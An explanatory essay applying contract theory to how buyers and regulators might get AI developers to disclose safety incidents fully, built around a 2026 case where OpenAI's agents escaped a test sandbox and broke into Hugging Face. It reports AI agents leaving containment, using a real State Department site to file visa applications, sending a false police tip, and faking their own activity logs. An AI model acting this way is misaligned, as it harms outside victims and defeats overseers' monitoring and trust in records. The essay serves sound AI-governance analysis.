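# Contracts for full disclosure of safety incidents by AI developers

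## What problem is a disclosure contract meant to solve?

Under a disclosure contract, one party rewards another for sharing information that the other would rather keep to itself. Most of the ideas behind it come from contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements between people who do not know the same things. A government agency buying an AI system, a business customer or an insurer might want the system's developer to disclose safety incidents, such as a model getting out of its test environment. The developer usually learns of these incidents first and often loses by revealing them. One possible remedy is a contract that runs over several periods and continues only while the developer discloses fully. Nobody appears to have tested such a contract with an AI developer, so the case for it rests on theory and on experience elsewhere.

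### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company traced the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but said it did not know whose model powered them. Five days later OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability.

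OpenAI gave more dates on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, one internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have. On 5 July, after an outage, the company opened a security incident, but the leaders who handled it did not recognize the significance of what the agents had been doing. A security alert on 19 July set off an investigation, which connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI notified the victim and went public on 21 July.

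OpenAI announced the link one day after finding it, which is hard to fault. But by then Hugging Face had published its own account, brought in forensic specialists and gone to law enforcement, so OpenAI might not have been able to keep the link secret. The episode therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

Later cases bear on that question but don't settle it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after July, developers found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, noted that Reuters had linked OpenAI to a further incident, in May, that the company had not made public. By October, four developers had disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorized action by AI agents, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI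 agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a security company executive. The executive counts more than 80. In one of these cases, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that OpenAI was arguably not obliged to report the July incident. The laws of California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category has three conditions: the model must deceive its own developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".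 Arnold and Llerena thought it debatable whether the incident met the first two conditions, and considered the third the hardest to meet.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gave a more direct reason, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, since the test measured hacking ability and not deception. On 10 August, a California official told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Only California's law could have applied, because the reporting duties in the other two states had not yet begun.

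OpenAI volunteered the information, and doing so hurt the company. By 7 August, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) was describing a crisis that was costing OpenAI millions. California's attorney general announced an investigation, and members of Congress demanded records. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains why disclosure is risky for companies in general. A good report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and a plaintiff or prosecutor can use those facts as readily as a safety researcher can. Arnold and Llerena add that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than companies that do not. The **disclosure cost** is the total of all these losses, along with lost sales, exposed secrets and staff time.

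### The basic terms

Economists call the party that offers a contract the **principal** and the party that works under it the **agent**. If a benefits office buys a chatbot, the office is the principal and the developer is the agent. This can be confusing because engineers also use "AI agent" for software that acts on its own. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would be the agent in the economic sense, and the programs that broke in would be part of what it has to report.

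An **incident** is harder to define, and no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) offers a working definition based on effects, as an event that caused real-world harm or a **near miss**, which could have caused harm but did not. In October 2026, three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a definition based on control. As summarized in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, and a "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

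The choice of definition affects which events get reported. During tests in 2026, an Anthropic model could not load a practice copy of a government form, so it found the real one on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, so a rule that counts only harm would probably miss the episode, but Hoefer thinks it looks a lot like a control incident. A near miss might be a model that starts probing for a way out of its test environment before an engineer shuts it down. Any disclosure contract has to list which of these events are reportable. **Full disclosure** then means that the developer reports every reportable incident it knows of, including the most damaging.

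The qualification "it knows of" separates two problems. **Hidden information** is something the agent knows and the principal does not. On 20 July, for example, OpenAI knew whose models had attacked Hugging Face, and the public did not. **Hidden action** is what the agent does or neglects to do out of the principal's sight, such as how hard it looks for incidents. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic took 72 days to detect it. No reward for candor could have produced a report in August, because Anthropic did not yet know of the incident.

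A badly designed reward could even make detection worse. If a developer loses out only when it knows about an incident, it has a reason not to look for incidents. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in legislation that requires reporting only as a result of a risk assessment, without any minimum standard for the assessment, because a company then gains by doing it less rigorously or not at all.

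**Hard evidence** is information that its holder can withhold but cannot fake. A log recorded by a victim's own servers comes close, since the developer doesn't write it. The developer's own records are less reliable. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents in the OpenAI case had faked parts of their own activity logs. The October federal guidance accordingly recommends tamper-resistant logging. Without it, a developer that discloses all its records may still be disclosing false ones.

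**Commitment** is the principal's ability to bind itself in advance to how it will respond to a report. Suppose an agency promises that an honest report will never by itself end a contract. If a developer expects the agency to break this promise once a serious incident reaches the newspapers and legislators demand cancellation, it will trust the promise less and may not report the incident.

### What the law already requires

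Three US states and the European Union have reporting rules for the most powerful models. The state laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Incident reporting begins | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services |
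| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | State of New York |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | European AI Office |

The California terms come from National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), which puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The New York deadline and start date come from Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The Illinois act takes effect in 2027, but according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the reporting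 duty and a new requirement for annual independent audits begin in 2028. Illinois penalties rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

Europe's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers sign to show how they meet the AI Act, requires much fuller reports than the American state laws do. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories must describe the chain of events and analyze the root cause. They must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident and a final report within 60 days after that. Arnold and Llerena read the state laws as requiring little more than a date and a brief summary.

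There is no comparable federal statute. In October 2026, a White House task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but the guidance NIST and its partner agencies issued that month is voluntary.

The largest gap in the state laws, which the Hugging Face incident exposed, is that an event can be alarming and injure an outside company without meeting the threshold. Near misses are even further from meeting it. Rules that judge each event alone also overlook harm that builds up across many small ones. It is also unclear when the deadlines start. California's 15 days run from when a developer "discovers" an incident, but Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that the statute doesn't define the word. A company could be said to discover an incident when one research team sees odd behavior in May,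 or when its security leaders understand it in July.

These laws do little for customers directly, because California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records acts. There are sensible reasons for confidentiality, including trade secrets and security, but a hospital or bank that relies on a model may never learn what the state knows about it.

A contract could close several of these gaps. The parties can write their own list of reportable events, include near misses and events during testing, and specify that the reporting deadline runs from the moment any employee on a named team sees the problem. They can also require a root-cause analysis and direct reporting to the customer. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop saw a need for stronger contract provisions on incident notification, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security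 Gaps*.

Legislators could close much of the gap in coverage themselves. OpenAI has asked California to do some of this, and supports mandatory monitoring of models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). But a developer can still quietly ignore a wider duty to report. The chair of the California committee that held the August hearing said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, and the state can impose it only if it learns of the violation. Singer and colleagues (2026) broadly favor the California approach in *Trust but Verify*, but accept that the state must still ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents. The harder task for a contract is therefore to make it in a developer's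 interest to report incidents that nobody else would have discovered.

### Four kinds of contract

Suppose a government agency buys access to a model for $10 million a year. Under **fixed pay**, it pays the $10 million whatever the developer reports. Fixed pay is the simplest form of **unconditional pay**, which can vary but does not depend on what the developer discloses. A fee that rises with the number of queries is also unconditional. Unconditional pay gives the developer no monetary reason to report unless outsiders treat silence as the worst possible news, a result economists call unraveling.

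A **one-period bonus for reporting** pays the developer extra when it discloses an incident. The agency has to confirm that the incident was real and worth paying for, but it does not have to discover incidents itself. Under a **one-period penalty for concealment**, the developer forfeits money if the agency later learns of an incident the developer concealed, so the deterrent is only as strong as the agency's chance of finding out. In both cases, the parties make all payments within the period, and nothing about next year depends on the outcome.

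Under a **renewal contract**, the agency or someone acting for it judges at the end of each period how completely the developer reported its incidents. This **disclosure rating** determines whether the relationship continues. A developer tempted to hide an incident therefore has to weigh the disclosure cost against its **continuation value**, which is everything it expects to earn from the rest of the relationship, in today's money. That value could far exceed any bonus the agency would pay for a single report, but it could also be very small if the developer has other customers waiting or doubts that the agency would ever leave.

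### Rating disclosure and rating safety

A renewal contract based on a safety rating instead of a disclosure rating would discourage the disclosure it is meant to encourage. Suppose one developer knows of twelve reportable incidents and reports all twelve, while another knows of three and reports one. The second developer does better on a count of reported incidents, but the first does better on a disclosure rating because it reported every incident it knew of. If the agency renewed on the count, each honest report would bring termination closer, and the developer would bear the disclosure cost and then lose the contract as well.

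The agency can still respond to danger, and twelve incidents may be a good reason to suspend a particular model or insist on repairs. But it has to avoid ending the whole relationship because the developer told it the truth, which may be difficult if the incidents are serious enough.

Some evaluators already assess incident reporting separately from safety performance. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. But that finding is about policies, and a company could publish an excellent policy and still hide its worst incident. To judge whether a developer's reports are complete, a rater needs some estimate of how many incidents the developer knew about, and the developer is best able to hide that number.

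## When would developers disclose everything without a contract?

Developers on fixed pay would still reveal their full record if buyers assumed the worst of any developer that stayed silent, because every developer with a better record would gain by proving it. This is called the unraveling result because developers leave the silent group one at a time. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, proved it for a seller with no competitors. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved it for a salesman with many separate facts to reveal or withhold. Neither these papers nor the later models that build on them are about AI, so applying them to AI developers takes some judgment about which assumptions hold.

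### The argument step by step

Suppose five developers sell similar models. One has had no incidents, and the others have had one, two, three and four. Each developer knows its own number, but buyers know only that the five records are equally common. Buyers would pay $8 million a year for a model from a developer with no incidents and $2 million less for each incident, so they would pay nothing for a model from a developer with four. A developer can prove its number for free or stay silent, but it cannot lie.

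If all five stay silent, buyers pay each of them the average, $4 million. The developer with no incidents does better by proving its record and collecting $8 million. The remaining four are worth only $3 million on average, so the developer with one incident does better by proving its record and collecting $6 million. Each disclosure lowers the average for those still silent, which gives the next-best developer a reason to disclose too.

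| Records of the developers still silent | Price of a silent developer | Best record in the group | Price if that developer proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 incidents | $4 million | 0 incidents | $8 million |
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | $3 million | 1 incident | $6 million |
| 2, 3 or 4 | $2 million | 2 incidents | $4 million |
| 3 or 4 | $1 million | 3 incidents | $2 million |
| 4 | $0 | 4 incidents | $0 |

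The developer with four incidents gains nothing by reporting them, but buyers know its record anyway, because no other developer would still be silent.

Milgrom's proof doesn't depend on the order of these steps, because it looks at an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course. Every developer can always prove its record, so none will accept less than its record is worth. Buyers who reason correctly don't overpay on average, so if one developer got more than its record is worth, another would have to get less. Each developer therefore gets exactly what its record is worth, which means that buyers have worked out every record.

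Vague statements don't help a developer with something to hide. Grossman's example is a seller of boxed apples who announces that a box holds at least six. Buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If a developer admitted to "no more than three incidents", buyers would similarly assume three and pay accordingly. Grossman also assumed that the seller would never meet the buyer again, which is when a seller is most tempted to hide information. In theory, then, developers would disclose everything even without competition or repeat business.

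It does need these four conditions:

- Reporting costs the developer nothing beyond the lower price that this buyer then pays.
- Buyers can verify a report, including any claim that it is complete.
- Buyers know that the developer knows its own record.
- Buyers read silence skeptically and act on what they infer.

### When reporting is costly

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident brought it a state investigation and demands from Congress, whatever its own customers made of the news. Verrecchia's model of 1983 adds a cost of this kind. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, restate it in a form that needs only three quantities. Let *x* be what buyers would pay if they knew the developer's record, *c* the cost of reporting and *τ* the value of *x* at which a developer is indifferent between reporting and silence. Then

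*τ* − *c* = E[*x* | *x* < *τ*].

The left side is what the developer at the cutoff keeps after it reports. The right side is the average value of all developers with worse records, which is what buyers pay a developer that doesn't report. Developers report only if they are above the cutoff.

Suppose developers' values are spread evenly between $0 and $8 million. The average value below the cutoff is then half the cutoff, so the cutoff is twice the cost of reporting. Developers worth less than the cutoff stay silent, so the unreported incidents are always the most damaging ones. If reporting costs $1 million, the cutoff is $2 million and the worst quarter of developers stay silent. If it costs $2 million, the worst half stay silent, and at $4 million nobody reports.

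Bertomeu and colleagues replace the simplifying assumption of a single fixed cost with a cost that varies from company to company, can depend on the news itself, and is hidden from outsiders. They prove that an equilibrium with full disclosure exists if and only if no developer's cost of reporting, *c*, exceeds *x*, the amount buyers will pay once they know the truth. Formally, *x* − *c* must be at least zero with probability one, where zero is the value of the worst possible record.

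For the five developers, the condition allows disclosure to cost up to $8 million for a clean record and $2 million less for each incident, falling to nothing at four incidents. With AI incidents, the cost probably rises as the record gets worse. A model that submits 20 incomplete visa applications embarrasses its developer, while a model that breaks into another company exposes its developer to lawsuits and prosecution. Suppose each reported incident costs $500,000. The developer with three incidents can afford to report, since it pays $1.5 million to earn $2 million. The developer with four would pay $2 million to earn nothing, so full disclosure fails for the record that buyers most need to know about.

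More than one outcome is possible in this example. If only the developer with four incidents stays silent, buyers pay a silent developer nothing, so the developer with three incidents reports them and keeps $500,000. Buyers can then infer that the silent developer had four incidents, but they never receive a report explaining what failed. If the developers with three and four incidents both stay silent, buyers pay each of them $1 million. The developer with three incidents would keep only $500,000 by reporting, so this outcome is also stable.

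Bertomeu and colleagues argue that companies will end up at the outcome where silence earns the most. The two silent developers could suggest to buyers that silence means three or four incidents. Those two, and no others, would benefit if buyers believed this, so buyers have good reason to believe it. By the same argument, companies will end up at partial disclosure whenever both full and partial disclosure are possible. On this theory, developers will therefore disclose everything only if full disclosure is the only equilibrium. This requires that, at any price buyers might pay for silence, the developers who would accept that price are worth less than it on average, so that the price could not last.

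Catastrophic risk could lead developers to disclose everything without a contract. When extreme losses are common enough, silence looks so alarming that every company prefers to report, even at a moderate cost. Bertomeu and colleagues analyze a distribution with this property and find that no company withholds anything if the fixed cost of reporting is less than the average distance of values from the middle of the distribution. AI incidents may well have such a distribution, given that legislators are writing laws about events that kill more than 50 people. But the result assumes that reporting a catastrophe costs no more than reporting a minor incident. If the cost rises with severity and eventually exceeds that average distance, developers can again withhold the worst incidents.

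The paper also fits its model to 19,060 yearly observations of companies deciding whether to issue earnings forecasts. Many of the forecasts were bad news, which should not happen if every company faces the same cost of disclosure and withholds everything below a cutoff. The estimates imply an average cost of about 1.8 standard deviations of earnings, with a spread of about 4. So companies with unusually low costs volunteer bad news while others hide similar news. OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 may also reflect an unusually low net cost of reporting, since the victim had already gone public.

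### When the developer may not know

A silent developer might be hiding something, or it might have nothing to report because it never looked. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) showed that this doubt alone stops unraveling, even if reporting is free.

Suppose there are 100 developers, of which 20 have not investigated their own systems and cannot prove that they haven't. The other 80 know their records, with 16 developers each at zero, one, two, three and four incidents. Buyers value an uninformed developer at the average, $4 million. In equilibrium, the 20 uninformed developers and the 32 with three or four incidents stay silent. These 52 developers are worth $112 million in total, or about $2.15 million each. A developer with three incidents would get only $2 million by reporting, so it stays silent, while a developer with two would get $4 million and reports.

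Jung and Kwon's general condition, in the notation of Bertomeu and colleagues, is

(1 − *q*)(*μ* − *τ*) = *q* ∫ *F*(*x*) d*x*,

where *q* is the chance that a developer is informed, *μ* is the average value, *F*(*x*) is the share of developers worth less than *x*, and the integral runs from the lowest value up to the cutoff *τ*. The left side is what uninformed developers lose because buyers suspect them of hiding something. The right side is what the hiding developers gain. In the example, the 20 uninformed developers lose about $37 million between them, and the 32 that hide their incidents gain the same amount.

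A developer with the worst record can gain by staying silent even when there is very little doubt that developers are informed. If only one developer in 100 is uninformed, silence is still worth about $190,000, while a developer with four incidents would get nothing by reporting them.

The doubt about whether AI developers know of their own incidents is much larger than that. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false police tip, so buyers have to allow that a developer that says it knew nothing may be telling the truth.

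These models also treat the chance of being informed as fixed, but an AI developer decides how hard to look for incidents. In the example, a developer has good reason to look, because an informed developer earns about $4.46 million on average and an uninformed one earns $2.15 million. Most of that advantage comes from proving a good record and collecting $6 million or $8 million for it, so a developer that cannot prove a good record has much less reason to look.

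Bertomeu and colleagues do find an equilibrium in which uninformed companies show that they aren't hiding bad news. Each publicly wastes as much money as buyers will then pay it, which no company with bad news would find worthwhile. In the example, an uninformed developer would have to waste $4 million to earn $4 million, so this is hardly a practical remedy.

### When nobody can prove a clean record

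Unraveling starts with the best developer separating itself from the rest by proving that it had no incidents. A developer can prove that an incident happened by producing logs, messages and a damaged system, but no document proves that nothing happened. Milgrom explicitly says that his result depends on buyers being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," as well as facts about the product.

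The five developers could all stay silent if each can show buyers any of its incidents but cannot prove that there are no more. The developer with a clean record has nothing to show, so it gets the $4 million that buyers pay when a developer stays silent. If the developer with one incident reports it, buyers can't distinguish it from a developer that had four and is showing one. If buyers think such a report is equally likely to come from any of the four developers with incidents, they will pay $3 million, the average for that group. That is less than a silent developer gets, so nobody reports.

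Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, studies a similar problem in hedge funds. A new fund often trades with its own money before it opens to investors, who don't know when that trading began. The manager can leave out poor early results by presenting a record that starts later, so investors cannot rule out worse results before the record begins, however long it is. Jiang finds that some concealment survives in equilibrium, as earlier papers did for other kinds of evidence. Similarly, a customer who has read ten incident reports from an AI developer cannot know whether there was an eleventh incident.

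More documents would not necessarily prevent selective disclosure. Milgrom considered a salesman whose buyer can absorb only some of the available facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always presents the most favorable ones. An agency with a small staff faces the same difficulty if a developer gives it millions of pages of agent logs and suggests which to read first.

Grossman described another way for sellers to reveal quality that they cannot prove. They offer a warranty against an event that both sides can observe later, such as a car breaking down, and buyers take anything short of full cover as a sign of poor quality. A developer could promise compensation for any unreported incident that later comes to light. This promise is persuasive only if hidden incidents usually come to light. If they rarely do, a developer with four incidents can make the same promise as a developer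 with none.

### When buyers do not punish silence

Buyers might not think about what silence means. If they paid every silent developer $4 million, the developers with three and four incidents would stay silent and be overpaid by a combined $6 million. Researchers have tested in laboratories how skeptical people are of silence. The AI market gives some reason to doubt that buyers are skeptical enough. The Future of Life Institute found five leading developers without a published incident-reporting framework, and all five continued to sell their models. Buyers may have had other reasons to stay, such as a lack of better suppliers, but they evidently did not treat silence as disqualifying.

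Skepticism can also fail because the buyer has too few options. Unraveling assumes that a slightly better record always earns a slightly better response, as it does when the price can adjust freely. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) studies buyers who choose among a few actions. In one example, the seller profits only if the buyer takes a full package, which the buyer wants when expected quality is at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The seller can describe every quality above 0.5 in the same way and still sell the full package, because the average quality in that group is 0.75. Sellers between 0.5 and 0.75 make sales they would otherwise lose, and those above 0.75 have no reason to reveal their quality because they sell the full package either way.

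An agency that can only accept or reject a developer is in a similar position. Suppose it pays a fixed price and accepts any developer it expects to have had at most two incidents. If all five developers stay silent, it expects two incidents from each and accepts them all. The developer with a clean record already has the contract and gains nothing by proving its record. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium if the agency rejects every silent developer. Shishkin and colleagues show that the same market can support full disclosure, heavy concealment and a range of outcomes in between. This matters for a renewal contract because renewing or ending a relationship is also a choice between two actions.

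### When hiding an incident can lead to a lawsuit

Fear of discovery might lead companies to disclose bad news even where buyers' skepticism does not. Toyota paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation into how it had handled unintended acceleration in its cars. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) uses that case, among others, to motivate a model of a company whose value can drop from 1 to 0. The manager sees the drop immediately and can report it for free. Outsiders discover a hidden drop at an average rate of *μ* per year, and the company then pays an expected penalty of *θ*. Hiding the drop therefore costs an average of *μθ* a year, while the company can gain at most 1 a year by appearing sound.

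The manager reports all bad news if *μθ* is at least 1, which means that the penalty is at least as large as the gain from a clean reputation over the time a secret lasts on average. For example, if hidden incidents surface after two years on average, the penalty must be worth at least two years of that gain.

California's maximum fine of $1 million is far too small by this measure. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $500 million and earns 1 percent of it, or $5 million a year, because it appears free of incidents. The fine alone would make it disclose everything only if hidden incidents surfaced within about ten weeks on average and the state always imposed the maximum. Lawsuits would add to the penalty, but only for incidents that injure someone who can sue.

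The manager delays reporting bad news when penalties are weaker. Suppose that proving good news is too expensive to be worthwhile, as it would be for a developer that cannot prove a clean record. A permanent drop in value happens once every two years on average, and hidden drops surface after another two years on average. The penalty equals 1.2 years of the gain from hiding, so *μθ* is 0.6. Buyers pay the full price of 1 at first and less as they grow more suspicious. According to the model's equations, the price takes 16 months to fall to 0.6, and the manager reports no bad news until then. After that, the manager reports at random times, with an average wait of another 16 months if nobody discovers the problem first.

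The timing of disclosure has to be random. If buyers expected bad news on a particular day, silence on that day would reassure them and raise the price, which would reward the manager for hiding the news. When drops are rare enough relative to the rate of discovery, and penalties are low, the price never falls far enough to make reporting worthwhile. Managers wait even longer if the problem might go away, as when a developer hopes to patch a flaw before anyone notices it. Marinovic and Varas also predict that a company whose product has a fixed life will hold back bad news until shortly before that life ends. Nobody had tested this prediction when they published it, but AI developers replace their models often enough to make it a concern.

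The model may overpredict disclosure of AI incidents, because it assumes that bad news is free to report and that reporting it removes the threat of a lawsuit. Marinovic and Varas cite conflicting work from 1994 on the second assumption. Skinner argues that early disclosure makes a lawsuit less likely, while Francis, Philbrick and Schipper suggest that it can trigger one. OpenAI's experience is closer to what Francis, Philbrick and Schipper suggest, at least for investigations.

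Adding paid whistleblowers does not produce full disclosure either. In a second version of the model, an investigator decides how hard to look for concealment and earns a reward for proving it. If companies never hid anything, the investigator would have no reward to earn and would stop looking, which would make hiding safe again. Some concealment therefore always remains, however large the penalty. This result depends on the investigator being free to stop looking, so an inspector required to keep checking would avoid this problem.

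### What a contract would have to repair

Some of these failures are financial, and a contract can address them by compensating a developer for the cost of reporting or penalizing it for staying silent. But the incentive has to grow with the severity of the developer's record. When each reported incident costs $500,000, the developer with three incidents needs another $500,000 to prefer reporting to the $1 million it could get by staying silent. The developer with four incidents needs $2 million, even after everyone else has reported and it would get nothing by staying silent. A flat reward of $1 million would therefore lead the developer with three incidents to report, but not the one with four.

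Problems with the principal's own behavior are easier to fix. A contract can state in advance the consequences of silence and how the principal will respond to a report, so that disclosure no longer depends on buyers drawing the right inference. It can also allow responses other than acceptance and rejection, such as a lower fee or a shorter extension. The principal must commit to these terms for them to work.

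Even if a developer is paid to report incidents, it can't prove that it has reported all of them. A developer that reports eleven incidents and hides a twelfth looks the same as one that had only eleven, and it would collect the same reward. Paying for known incidents also gives a developer no reason to search for unknown ones. A contract would have to set a minimum standard for monitoring and give the principal some source of evidence that the developer doesn't control, such as tamper-resistant logs, audits on a fixed schedule or reports from victims. Later theoretical work identifies contracts that can restore full disclosure, but they too depend on what the principal can observe.

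## What do fixed pay and one-period incentives achieve?

Fixed pay can leave a developer with no reason to report an incident. A large enough bonus for reporting or penalty for concealment can make reporting worthwhile within a single period. But a bonus also offsets part of the developer's loss from an incident, so it can weaken the incentive to prevent incidents. Most of the theory comes from work on law enforcement and company managers, and none of it is about AI.

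### The one-period condition

Suppose a developer has a reportable incident with probability *p* = 0.2 in each period and always knows when it has one. If it conceals the incident, the agency finds out before the period ends with probability *q* = 0.5. Reporting the incident costs the developer $1 million, and the agency's fee is $10 million a year. In units of $100,000, these amounts are *c* = 10 and *w* = 100.

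Under fixed pay, a developer with an incident keeps 90 if it reports and 100 if it doesn't. The fee is part of both amounts, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the agency doubled the fee, the developer would compare 190 with 200 and still not report.

Now let the agency pay a bonus *b* for a report and charge a penalty *F* when it discovers concealment. The developer reports if

*w* + *b* − *c* ≥ *w* − *qF*, which simplifies to *b* + *qF* ≥ *c*.

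With no bonus, the penalty *F* must be at least 20, because the developer expects to pay it only half the time. *F* includes everything the developer loses on discovery, even losses outside the contract. If the developer would lose 10 when someone else broke the news, the agency would have to add a penalty of only 10.

The necessary penalty rises quickly as discovery becomes less likely:

| Chance of discovery | Smallest penalty with no bonus | Smallest penalty with a bonus of 5 |
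|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 100 |

If an agency can punish concealment only by withholding the period's pay, the penalty can't exceed the fee, so the fee must be at least 20. A higher fee then encourages disclosure, but only because the developer can lose it, so it is no longer fixed pay.

The agency must also still be holding the money when it discovers the concealment. If it pays the annual fee of 100 in monthly installments, only about 8 remains unpaid in the last month, which is too little to deter concealment. It would have to hold back at least 20 until the end of the year, and longer if it tends to discover incidents later.

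Fixed pay does affect whether the developer signs the contract. A developer that reports every incident loses *pc* = 2 per period on average, so it will want a fee 2 higher than it would accept if it could hide incidents. A bonus of 10 would also cost the agency an average of 2 per period. Hermalin and Weisbach make a similar point about chief executives. When a company's owners choose to receive more precise information, the executive is worse off, so the owners have to pay more to keep the executive, whatever the information turns out to be.

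### How a bonus weakens prevention

The disclosure cost discourages reporting, but it also gives a developer that always reports an incentive to prevent incidents. Each reported incident costs the developer *c* − *b*, so raising the bonus weakens that incentive. If a safeguard would cut the probability of an incident from 0.2 to 0.1, the developer would pay at most 0.1(*c* − *b*) for it.

| Bonus | Smallest penalty that brings out a report | Developer's loss from a reported incident | Most it would pay for the safeguard |
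|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | −5 (a gain) | Nothing, since the safeguard would lose it 0.5 |

Once the bonus covers *c*, the developer no longer loses by having incidents. It may still want to prevent them for other reasons, such as damage to its own systems, but the contract gives it no additional reason to do so. If the bonus is above 10, the developer profits from each incident and might even stage a harmless one.

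The agency could easily pay too much, because it doesn't know exactly what a report costs the developer. If it offers a flat bonus of 50 to get developers to report incidents that cost them 50 to disclose, a developer whose incident costs only 10 makes a profit of 40. Tying the bonus to severity would help, but the agency would need its own way to judge severity.

Bonuses have an advantage over penalties when the developer has to look for incidents. A penalty that applies only to known incidents gives the developer a reason not to look, since finding one costs it 10. A bonus of 10 removes that loss. The agency could instead charge the penalty for any unreported incident that comes to light, whether or not the developer knew about it. The penalty would then have to exceed 20, to cover the cost of looking as well as reporting.

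Almazan, Banerji and de Motta (2007), in *Attracting Attention*, find the same conflict between disclosure and effort in a model of company managers. A manager works hard or doesn't, learns privately how the company is doing, and decides whether to make an announcement that will attract investigation by traders. When the manager is hard to motivate, the best contract encourages announcements only if the company's shares are undervalued. Rewarding a manager for revealing bad news would weaken the incentive to work hard, to the extent that the manager's past actions caused that news. The model's shareholders can accept silence about bad news, unlike an agency that wants to know about dangerous incidents. Because the harm to effort depends on the manager's past actions, a bonus for disclosing an incident does less harm when the developer could not have prevented it.

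### Lower penalties for those who report

The agency can avoid the conflict if its penalty for concealment is large enough. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, study an authority that examines some fraction of the population and fines anyone it finds to have done harm. They then let people confess in return for a smaller, certain fine, equal to the full fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The expected fine for doing harm stays the same, so deterrence is unchanged, but people now confess and the authority saves the cost of examining them.

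The result also holds when harm happens by chance, as when a firm takes precautions against a chemical spill and reports any spill that occurs anyway. Kaplow and Shavell add that their reasoning applies to private contracts, such as an employer's policy of treating staff more leniently if they admit to theft.

In their model, confessing costs a person nothing beyond the fine. An AI developer also bears the disclosure cost, so the agency should set the fine for a reported incident at *qF* − *c*. Suppose the penalty for concealment is 40, and hiding an incident therefore costs the developer 20 on average. Disclosure costs it 10, so the agency can charge a further 10, or slightly less so that the developer prefers to report. The developer then reports, and it would still pay up to 2 for the safeguard, as much as if the agency offered no leniency.

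If the penalty for concealment is 20, the charge for reporting falls to zero, and below 20 it becomes a bonus. The most a developer can lose by reporting is *qF*, because it would hide the incident if reporting cost more. This also limits how much the contract can encourage prevention. An agency that wants both disclosure and stronger prevention has to raise either the penalty for concealment or the chance of discovering it.

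Kaplow and Shavell also show whom the authority should examine when harmful acts differ in severity. It should examine people who report nothing most often, people who report minor harms less often, and people who admit to the worst harms not at all. People who report minor harms still need checking because they may be hiding something worse. The rule needs adjusting for AI developers because each person in the model commits at most one harmful act. A developer could report one terrible incident and hide another, so the agency should keep auditing developers even after they report the worst kind of incident.

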